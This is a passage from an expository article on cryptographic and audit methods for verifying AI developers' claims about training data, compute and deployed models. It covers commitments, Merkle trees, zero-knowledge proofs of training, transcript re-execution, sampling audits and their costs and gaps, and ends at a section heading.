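# Linking cryptographic commitments about AI models to what was actually trained, run and declared

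## What a proof about a committed model does and does not show

Outsiders have no good way to check many of the claims AI developers make, such as which data went into a model, how much computation its training took, and whether the model that answers customers is the one that safety testers examined. Some of these claims carry legal weight. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk once its training passes about 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting computation). *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that regulators learn the amount of computation used from the company that trained the model. Giving an inspector full access would settle much of this, but companies resist because the training data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which together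 make up the model) are trade secrets. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) adds that the company under audit has typically paid the auditor.

Cryptography lets a developer prove statements about a file without revealing it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the file's contents. The proof covers only the committed file, so its usefulness to a regulator depends on how firmly the commitment is linked to the data the chips processed, the deployed model and the machines that did the work. That usefulness also depends on anything the developer did not declare.

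### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Hashes are easy to compute, but there is no known practical way to find a file that produces a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, while the SHA-256 hash of those weights takes up 32 bytes. If a developer publishes that hash, anyone who later receives the weights can check whether even one bit has changed.

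A bare hash can leak what it covers. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of a one-word answer to the question "Did the training data include patient records?" Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing a long random string *s* with the message *m* before hashing, so that the published value is *c* = Com(*m*; *s*). To open the commitment, the developer reveals *m* and *s*, and others recompute *c*. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties that such a scheme needs. It must be hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding, meaning that nobody can open *c* to a different message. In the example, hiding prevents outsiders from testing "yes" and "no", because they would also have to guess *s*, and binding prevents a developer who committed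 to "no" from later finding a random string that makes "yes" fit.

A training set may hold a billion documents, and a verifier may want to look at only one. The usual tool is a Merkle root, one hash that commits to many items. For four documents with hashes h1 to h4, the developer hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, h3 and h4 together to get h34, and h12 and h34 together to get the root, which is published. To show that document 3 belongs to the set, the developer gives the verifier the document, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3, then h34, then the root, and compares it with the published one. For a billion documents, the developer would supply 30 hashes along with the document, or 960 bytes of hashes at 32 bytes each.

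Real proposals use the same parts. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer publishes a single hash before training starts, covering a description of the architecture and procedure and the Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a commitment over a digest of every training example and a manifest that ties the data sources, preprocessing code and eligibility rules to that commitment.

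### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals the secret file, but a zero-knowledge proof lets the developer, as the prover, convince a verifier that a statement about the file is true without showing it. Garg, Goel and colleagues describe the simplest form in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*. Given a public function f and a public output x, the prover shows that it knows some secret w, called the witness, with f(w) = x. The function can be any computation, including the training of a model.

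A classroom example shows how this is possible. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, shows them again and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls had the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

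Three properties make such a procedure a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness as the requirement that, for every efficient malicious prover and every false statement, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability. The definition is limited to efficient provers because one with unlimited computing power might break the underlying mathematics. Soundness applies only to false statements, so it does not prevent a prover from proving a true statement that is irrelevant to what the verifier needs to know.

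Some systems accept a lower, stated probability of catching errors in exchange for speed. In a scheme from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor checks a large matrix multiplication by verifying only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability of missing all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry per million is wrong, the check finds an error less than 0.5% of the time.

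When a commitment is a hash, a proof that a matching dataset exists shows almost nothing. SHA-256 has far more possible inputs than outputs, so practically any published hash must have some file that matches it, even if nobody has ever seen that file. The prover has to show that it *knows* a matching dataset, a requirement that cryptographers call knowledge soundness.

### The statement behind a proof of training

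Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write out the statement for XGBoost, a widely used method that builds a model from many small decision trees. Their version treats training as a fixed function of the data. Neural networks also need random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the form below adds a random input r. The public part consists of the training program Train and two commitments, C_D for the dataset and C_M for the model. The prover shows that it knows a dataset D, a model M, a value r and two random strings s_D and s_M such that:

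- C_D = Com(D; s_D), so D opens the published data commitment;
- C_M = Com(M; s_M), so M opens the published model commitment;
- M = Train(D, r), so running the program on D with the randomness r gives exactly M.

As a toy example, let Train be the rule "take the average", let D be the three numbers 2, 4 and 9, and let M be 5. The verifier sees the commitments C_D and C_M and a proof. It can conclude that the number committed to in C_M is the average of the three numbers committed to in C_D, but it learns none of the four numbers.

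The proof also has to come from a sound system. Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so a value that grows too large wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a cheating prover can cause such an overflow on purpose and make a model pass the check even though the training program did not produce it. They report soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference, and they add range checks to close the overflow gap.

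A protocol described as a "proof of training" does not necessarily prove the statement above. *zkLLMPoT* has the phrase in its title, but its protocol proves what score a committed model gets on a test. The auditor first fixes a scoring rule, the trainer commits to the weights, the auditor picks the test texts, and the trainer then proves the score. This order keeps the trainer from tuning the model to the test. The method is comparatively quick, taking 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, for the operations that the prototype covers. An earlier system that proves the training itself needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image model. But Liang and colleagues state that the relation they prove leaves out the learning process. In the toy case, the auditor would learn how well the number 5 does on a quiz, but not where the 5 came from.

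*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a circuit that compares the training data with public hashes, computes the model's loss on those data (a measure of how badly it predicts them) and checks the loss against a threshold. The loss check alone would still pass a model that had also trained on plenty of other data. Two proofs with the same label can support quite different conclusions, so anyone who relies on a proof has to read the relation it proves.

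### What the definition leaves open

Even the full relation, which includes M = Train(D, r), covers only two commitments and a program, so it leaves out everything else a regulator might care about.

A proof that M came from D does not show that the developer uses M, and the developer can still answer customers with some other model. Garg and colleagues compare this with financial audits, where everybody sees the same balance sheet that the auditor certified. With AI, the auditor certifies a model but the public sees only its answers, so it is hard to detect whether the developer has swapped the model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that this problem drew considerable attention among the researchers it gathered in May 2026, because the results of an outside evaluation may not hold for a modified version of the model. A separate proof for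 each answer can tie it to C_M, but this takes more computation.

The relation also does not cover the label on a commitment. C_D fixes a string of bytes, and the claim that those bytes are "licensed medical texts collected in 2025" comes from a press release or a manifest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs that fetch data from the web. Cryptography can establish that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining in New York. Work on training proofs mostly sets the issue aside. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes from its threat model any provider who freely chooses or forges the committed dataset, and describes this as consistent with existing work.

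Further proofs about D can narrow the gap. Melissaris and colleagues rely on them to show, for instance, that a dataset leaves out certain protected works. Such proofs help only to the extent that a program can recognise the forbidden material in the bytes. A filter that looks for exact copies will pass a text with one comma moved. It can also pass text written by another model trained on the forbidden works, since that text need not contain exact copies. Proofs about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, have a similar limit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* starts its chain of proofs from a committed set of starting weights, so the proofs do not cover what went into those weights.

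The proof also doesn't show when or where the model was trained. M = Train(D, r) is a mathematical relation between files, and it holds no matter who computed it, when, or on what machine. The XGBoost proof is a clear example, because its checker never repeats the training. Ordinary XGBoost builds trees one after another, growing each from the root down, while the checker takes the finished trees and works through many of them in parallel, from the leaves up. The verifier learns that these trees are the ones the program would produce. A dated commitment shows that the file existed by the time the developer published the hash, but it doesn't set an earliest date.

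Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to add the missing link to physical computation. After the trainer has published its commitment, the auditor draws random positions in the dataset, and the trainer must run one full training step on the examples at those positions and prove that it did so. Because nobody could have predicted the draw, that step must have happened after the commitment. The proof still does not show which chips ran the step. If the trainer supplies all the evidence, it could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call "phantom computations", so they also want a device on the network cables that independently hashes the traffic between machines.

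The largest gap is that a proof of training doesn't show that the prover has trained no other model. The proof has the form "the prover knows a D, an r and an M such that…", which shows that the prover has at least one such set but doesn't rule out others. A proof can cover everything inside a committed set, for example by showing that no document in D matches a blocklist, because the commitment fixes what is in the set. But "this company has trained no other model" is a claim about everything on the company's hard drives and in its data centres, and no commitment fixes those. In the toy case, the developer who averaged 2, 4 and 9 may have a second list that was never committed.

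### Declared and undeclared activity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) places this gap in a larger scheme, adapted from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not been formally peer reviewed when it appeared. Under the scheme, the prover, which may be a company or a state, must confidentially report which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it does with them, including the weights, the training and usage data and the code. Its declared activity is whatever it reports, openly or in committed form. Anything it leaves out that falls within the scope of the rule is undeclared activity.

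The rules they have in mind concern "large-scale" computing, which they define as the amount of work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They build the scheme on chips because data and algorithms take up too little space to track, and because electricity has too many other uses. To know that all large-scale use follows the rules, a verifier has to reach four subgoals:

- 1.A, declared uses are accurate: the prover really did the training, the serving of answers or the other work that it reported.
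- 1.B, declared uses have the required properties. An accurate declaration can describe a violation, such as a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences.
- 2.A, declared clusters hide no other large-scale work.
- 2.B, there are no hidden clusters, whether in one building or spread over many sites.

If all four hold, then no large-scale use of chips can have broken the rules. A proof of training helps establish only the part of 1.A that concerns training. A proof of a test score, like the one in *zkLLMPoT*, or a proof about the contents of a dataset helps establish 1.B. A proof about a committed file does not directly help with 2.A or 2.B. Other tools also have limits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which uses the same numbering, leaves 1.B out of scope and notes that a monitor on a data centre's outside connection does not directly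 prevent covert work inside. The monitor does make it harder to get the results out.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. A rational prover who wants to cheat will choose the route the verifier is least likely to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime would detect 99% of violations under 1.A, 95% under 1.B, 90% under 2.A and 30% under 2.B, which covers hidden clusters. The average is 78.5%, but a rational cheat would build a hidden cluster, so the verifier would have about a 30% chance of catching the violation. Raising the 99% to 99.99% would not change that. Adding a second, independent method that also detects hidden clusters 30% of the time would raise the chance to 51%.

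The argument is a heuristic, with caveats. A hidden cluster is expensive, so a prover may prefer a cheaper route with a higher risk of discovery. A prover can also split a violation between undeclared work on declared chips and work on hidden chips, keeping each part below the threshold. The suggested remedy is a margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the level in the overall rule. Nobody has measured detection probabilities like those in the example, so neither side can be sure which link is the weakest. The ordering still gives a verifier reason to ask what a regime has for each subgoal before asking how good any one of its tools is.

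### A cluster of 20,000 chips

A developer could declare a cluster of 20,000 chips, train model A on 12,000 of them for 90 days, publish commitments to A and its dataset, and supply a valid proof of training. Over the same 90 days, it could train an undeclared model B on the other 8,000 chips, or 40% of the cluster. Using thousands of chips for three months is large-scale work by the RAND definition.

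The proof for A remains valid. The verifier's program takes the public statement (the two commitments for A and the training program) and the proof, and returns "accept" or "reject". B changes neither input, so the program returns "accept", as it would have if 8,000 chips had been idle. Soundness has not failed, because the statement about A is true. Zero knowledge ensures that the proof reveals nothing beyond that statement. The result would be the same if B had trained on forbidden data, or had started from a copy of A's weights halfway through the run. The program would reject only if the statement about A were false, for example if A had been trained on extra data that C_D does not cover.

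A proven limit on the computation used to train A doesn't rule out the training of B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP, and that each training step's proof add that step's FLOP to a running total and check the total against the limit. This total covers only the chain of steps from A's starting weights to A's final weights. A trainer that stays within the limit for A can use just as much computation on B, because B's training isn't counted.

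The developer satisfies subgoal 1.A for the training of A, and subgoal 2.B because it has declared every chip it owns. The violation falls under 2.A, and the chance of catching it depends on how the verifier can check that subgoal and on what the developer says about the 8,000 chips. If the developer leaves them out of its report of uses or calls them idle, the verifier has to find unrecorded work. If it claims that they were answering customers' questions, it has made a false declaration under 1.A, and the verifier can ask for the logged questions and answers and rerun a sample.

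## Linking model weights to the training run that produced them

A developer can support the claim that M = Train(D, r) by giving its training records to a verifier, who repeats parts of the run, or by keeping the records secret and supplying a zero-knowledge proof. Repeating parts of a run works on today's hardware and takes little compute, but the verifier sees the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides both, but for large models, producing one has so far taken far more compute than the training itself.

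### Training transcripts and re-execution

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a training transcript, the record of a training run, as the training data in order of use, the settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during the run). The settings include the design of the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights), the random seeds and, where possible, details of the software and hardware. Developers already save checkpoints throughout large runs, so keeping a transcript requires little extra record-keeping.

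Suppose the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 equal segments. The developer gives the verifier the transcript, and the verifier picks segment 412 at random. It loads checkpoint 411, trains on the data that the transcript lists for segment 412, and compares the resulting weights with checkpoint 412. If the developer used very different data in that segment, or made up the checkpoint, the two sets of weights will normally be far apart. Repeating ten segments takes 1% of the computation used in the original training. Repeating all 1,000 would take as much as the original training, and Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this routinely would need as much computation as all AI developers combined.

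The comparison needs a scale, because a gap of a given size means more in a segment where the weights barely moved. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the repeated and the recorded checkpoint by the average distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment i, and Ŵᵢ is the checkpoint produced by repeating the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both the original run and the repetition and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a threshold, but it will reject some honest developers if the threshold is low and accept some false segments if it is high.

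If a developer falsified ten of the 1,000 segments, a check of ten random segments would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. In training runs of small language models (GPT-2 Small and the Pythia models), the effect was on average strongest at the checkpoint right after the segment containing the document. The pattern was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million.

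The verifier uses the effect to estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. It measures how much the model's predictions improved during the segment, both on documents from the segment and on unused documents, which the developer never trained on. It then finds the level of improvement that 10% of the unused documents fall below. If the developer trained on the whole segment, very few of its documents will fall below that level. If the developer skipped half of them, that half will behave like unused documents, so at least 5% of the segment will fall below the level. Dividing 5% by 10% gives an upper estimate of 50% for the share skipped.

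The checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues call them heuristics, with no proof that they will withstand new attacks, and acknowledge that a transcript that is wrong about only a few documents will almost certainly pass. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights and will keep them secret. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, how to recognise data and code designed to pass a partial re-execution.

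### Why the same training gives different weights

Two honest runs of the same program on the same data normally produce slightly different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the order in which the threads finish varies from run to run. Each difference is tiny, but it affects every later training step.

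A verifier can accept small errors, as Choi and colleagues do, but the repeated checkpoint will then fail to match a published hash, and a developer may be able to hide a deviation smaller than the tolerance. The alternative is to make the chips add in a fixed order, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using eight H100 chips, and found that training slowed by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words), 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a passage to each other. The deterministic version of that operation alone ran 23% to 82% slower, depending on the length of the passage.

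These measurements leave out a problem with larger models. Developers often split a single matrix multiplication across the chips of a server, and the chips then add up their partial results over the links between them. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the settings that fixed the order of these additions reduced bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The team proposes custom software that would avoid this loss, but it is still only a design.

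### Fixing the seed before training

Training transcripts date back to proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for settling who owns a set of weights. The owner would present a transcript, on the assumption that a thief could not produce one that passes with less computation than training the model. In 2022, researchers showed that false transcripts took little computation to produce because the scheme let the trainer choose the starting weights and data batches. Statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random were too loose to prevent this.

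A company that wants to hide its use of forbidden training data might spend more on cheating than the model originally cost to train, though a model thief would gain nothing by doing so. Choi and colleagues therefore require that no trainer with realistic resources, even given a lot of time, can find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

Choi and colleagues' remedy is to have the trainer commit to a random seed before training. A seed is a number from which a program generates a sequence of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the program derives the starting weights and the data order from the seed, the verifier can derive them again and reject any transcript that differs. Without the early commitment, the trainer could search afterwards for a seed that fits a false account of the training. A verifier can also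 contribute part of the seed once the trainer has committed to the dataset, so that the trainer cannot try thousands of seeds beforehand. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures catch all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training so far

A proof of a training step has to cover three stages. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the program works out how each weight contributed to the errors. The optimiser then updates the weights. Proving all three is harder than proving that a finished model produced a single answer, and a training run repeats them many thousands of times.

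*zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built Kaizen, a system in which each step's proof also shows that the previous proof is valid. The verifier therefore needs only the last proof, whose size does not grow with the length of the run. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, so a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

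For language models, the published systems cover only fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys these systems. VeriLoRA proves one training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. Its proof fails if the trainer skips or reorders updates, changes the settings, or swaps in an example that the declared policy excludes.

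Much of the overhead of proving comes from a mismatch between proof systems and AI chips. GPUs are fast at multiplying low-precision numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, some of them 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues put the total GPU memory allocated for one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model at about 2.9 terabytes. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

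Zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation exist for models with more than a million parameters, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated one at that scale. The network in *zkDL* has 10 million parameters, and VGG-11 also has millions. VeriLoRA proves the backward pass on models with up to 13 billion, although training changes only the small matrices added to the model. Their paper describes *zkDL* and VeriLoRA in its review of earlier work, and also makes a narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. That claim is consistent with all of these systems, because they first convert the model to exact arithmetic and so prove a slightly different computation from the one an ordinary training run performs.

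### A protocol that proves a sample of the run

To save effort, the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues checks only a sample of the floating-point numbers that the GPUs actually produced. It starts with the single published hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The description of the procedure lists every operation in a training step, down to the rounding rule and the order of additions, and includes the seed for shuffling the data, but the auditor sees only a hash of this description.

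The trainer next proves one full training step, using examples that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the dataset. The paper calls this the genesis proof. A Merkle path for each example shows that it is at the named position in the committed dataset. The proof also shows that the forward pass, backward pass and update followed the committed description. A full step runs all of the declared code, so a trainer running a different program should fail. The genesis proof does not cover any later steps.

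During the run, the trainer hashes its intermediate results as it produces them. For every layer and every step it publishes the Merkle roots of six tables of numbers, among them the layer's input and output. A model of the size of Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each step adds 756 roots, which cover about 35 gigabytes of numbers. A hash chain fixes their order. Each link in the chain is

aₜ = H(aₜ₋₁ ‖ Cₜ ‖ nₜ ‖ t)

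where H is a hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, aₜ₋₁ is the previous link, Cₜ is the commitment to the results of step t, and nₜ is a hash of the network traffic during that step. Changing step 5 afterwards would change a₅ and every later link. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link.

The auditor reveals what it will examine only at this point. Before training, it drew a random audit seed and published a commitment to it. A fixed rule turns that seed into a selection of steps, layers and entries. Because the seed stays hidden during the run, the trainer cannot confine any cheating to the parts that won't be checked, and the commitment prevents the auditor from changing its selection.

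To answer a challenge, the trainer loads the weights it saved for the chosen step, repeats the step on its GPUs and extracts the numbers the auditor asked for. Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, in which each output entry combines a row of one matrix with a column of another. Suppose the row is (1, 2), the column is (3, 4) and the recorded output is 11. The trainer gives a checking program these five numbers, with Merkle paths that link them to the published roots. The program verifies the paths, computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 and compares the result with 11. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, so the auditor learns that the check succeeded without seeing the numbers. The method requires determinism, because a repeated step that differs from the original by one bit would not match the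 published roots.

The trainer also has to keep its old weights. At 810 gigabytes a copy, storing the weights from 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and storing them for every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. To store less, the trainer can save occasional checkpoints and replay parts of the run from them. Another option is to divide the run into windows, each with its own audit seed, and have the auditor finish checking each window before the trainer deletes its data. If the trainer cannot produce a sampled number, the auditor counts this as a failure and does not draw a replacement.

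The traffic hash nₜ in each link guards against an invented run because the device on the cables between servers produces it, not the trainer. When a sampled number has travelled between servers, the trainer must show that the number appears both in the trainer's own commitment and in the traffic the device hashed. This requires a device that the auditor can trust and a fixed rule for how the communication software arranges numbers in network packets. No stable public rule exists yet.

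The trainer can also commit to limits that every step proof checks, such as the FLOP cap. Other possible limits concern the number of tokens, the absence of a certain training phase, or the share of the dataset that a public classifier flags. The FLOP total comes from the committed description and not from a meter on the chips, so a trainer that wants to exceed the cap has to misdescribe the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three ways of doing so:

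- If the model is larger than declared, its weight tables can have the wrong shape, and a Merkle path into them then fails. Undeclared extra layers leave a mismatch in the backward pass and add network traffic.
- If the trainer runs more steps than declared, the device on the network counts more exchanges between servers than the hash chain has links.
- If the trainer uses more data than declared, some steps will have inputs that are missing from the committed dataset. With α times the declared data, a random check finds a declared input with probability 1/α, so Q checks all miss the extra data with probability α^−Q. For twice the declared data, seven checks miss it less than 1% of the time, because 2⁻⁷ is about 0.8%. For 10% extra data, the auditor needs 49 checks to reach the same level.

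### What a random sample catches

If a fraction f of the items in a record is wrong and an auditor checks k of them at random, the probability of missing every wrong item is (1 − f)ᵏ. For a table of numbers in which 1% of the entries are wrong, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues choose k = 4,605, which makes this probability about 10⁻²⁰. The number of checks needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of errors, so reaching the same probability when 0.1% of the entries are wrong takes about 46,000 checks.

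The formula also applies to training steps. If the trainer altered 1% of the steps and the auditor checks 300, the auditor misses every altered step with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and so catches the trainer about 95% of the time. The next table gives the chance of catching a trainer in a run of 100,000 steps.

| Altered steps | 300 steps checked | 1,000 steps checked | 3,000 steps checked |
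|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

These figures assume that the auditor always notices an alteration in a step it samples, which requires checking the whole step. If the trainer altered only one of the 126 layers and the auditor examined ten random layers in each sampled step, it would notice the alteration in about 8% of the altered steps it sampled, and the 95% in the first row would fall to about 21%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and describe the protocol as a way to detect cheating in bulk. A trainer that needs to alter only a handful of steps, for example to add a small set of forbidden documents, will probably escape detection.

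Hardware faults complicate this check because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning. The paper estimates roughly 120 or more such faults in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If 120 faults each spoiled a different step out of 100,000, a sample of 300 steps would include at least one spoiled step about 30% of the time. An honest trainer could not reproduce the committed numbers for that step. But if the auditor excuses such failures, a dishonest trainer can pass off its own changes as faults. The paper lists telling the two apart as an open problem.

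The probabilities apply only to steps in the published chain, so an auditor who samples model A's run in the 20,000-chip cluster can never draw a step from the undeclared model B.

### Costs and their status

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which they assume has a budget of $100 million. Only one component of this overhead estimate is based on a measurement of training. They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months of their June 2026 paper.

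| Item | Projected cost, as share of the training budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software that still needs optimising |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Proofs | about 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

The cost of the proofs depends on how much the auditor checks. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. The 0.33% covers ten complete steps and 10,600 smaller checks of single operations, single layers or short stretches of layers. If the trainer altered 1% of the steps, checking ten complete steps would catch this about 10% of the time. The smaller checks would raise that chance by an amount that depends on which operations the trainer changed. A 95% chance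 of catching the trainer would require proving 300 complete steps, which would cost about $4.3 million, or another 4% of the budget. For a FLOP cap alone, the paper estimates $15,000 to $25,000, because checking the model's shape, the step count and the data is much cheaper.

The paper contrasts its projection with an estimate by Baker and colleagues, which it quotes as roughly a 500,000-fold overhead for earlier zero-knowledge methods. The two figures correspond to different levels of assurance. Under the paper's assumptions, checking every multiplication in a single step would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years. Sampling the entries cuts that to seven hours, or to 25 minutes on 16,384 GPUs, which is still about 1,500 times as long as the one-second step the paper treats as typical. The overhead falls to a few per cent only because the auditor leaves almost all of the steps unproved. Earlier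 systems prove every step they cover, so they don't leave these gaps, but their overhead makes them impractical at the scale of a frontier model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that the assumed proving speed might also be too high for floating-point operations. Checking one multiplication could take about half or almost twice as many equations as they estimate. They consider a working proof of backpropagation in floating-point arithmetic the riskiest item on their list, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

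### Runs that the protocol does not cover

The protocol is designed for the main training phase of dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Several of the largest recent models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are instead mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. The trainer therefore cannot list the exact computation in advance, and a proof would also have to cover the router's choices. The protocol does not yet cover reinforcement learning either, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. A proof would have to show how the model produced the answers and how the trainer scored them.

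The network device monitors only traffic between servers. Chips in the same server exchange data over their own links, and the paper provides no independent way to observe that traffic. Runs that span several data centres pose a similar problem, because different parties may control different parts of the network.

The protocol also fixes the starting weights without showing where they came from. A trainer could train a model for months, commit to the result as its starting weights, and then run a short, fully proven continuation. The running total of FLOP would start at zero, and the genesis proof would pass because the first step from those weights would be genuine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the starting weights' origin as a later upgrade. For a run that claims to start from scratch, the rule that Choi and colleagues propose would require the starting weights to follow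 from a seed fixed in advance. The auditor could then regenerate the weights, or the trainer could prove that they match, and weights with months of earlier training would fail the comparison.

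## Linking a committed dataset to the data actually used

A developer who says that it trained a model on a million licensed medical articles, and on nothing else, makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- **The data are fixed.** The developer committed to a particular set of articles and cannot swap it later. A Merkle root is enough to establish this.
- **The developer used these data and no others.** Evidence for this has to come from the training run. It can be a proof of the updates, a repeated segment, or a statistical test of what the model remembers.
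- **The labels are true.** The articles really are medical, come from the stated source, carry licences that allow training, and contain nothing prohibited. Neither the hash nor a proof of training bears on this. A verifier has to rely on someone who vouches for the data, or on a program or person that reads them.

### Testing what a model remembers

Choi and colleagues introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data in 2023 for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. Their cheapest test uses the brief advantage that a language model has on text it has just trained on. They measure it with the loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. For a document d and a checkpoint W,

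memorization(d, W) = average loss of W on unused documents − loss of W on d

If W has an average loss of 3.00 on unused documents and 2.90 on d, d's score is the difference, 0.10. If the previous checkpoint scored 0.01 on d, the score rose by 0.09 during the segment. One such rise could be chance, but similar rises across many documents indicate that the developer trained on them between the two checkpoints.

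In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. The pattern disappeared when they scored the checkpoints against the wrong data order, and it persisted in a run that went through the data twice. A sample of 1% of the documents was enough to see it. They also tested the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained and published with their checkpoints and exact data order. The pattern weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, and was hard to see in the last checkpoints of the smallest model.

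*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites research arguing that nobody can reliably tell from a large model whether a particular record was in its training data, which is a reason to be sceptical of tests like this. The memorization test is less demanding, because the verifier has checkpoints from just before and just after the alleged use and pools the evidence from thousands of documents.

### Swapped, missing and extra data

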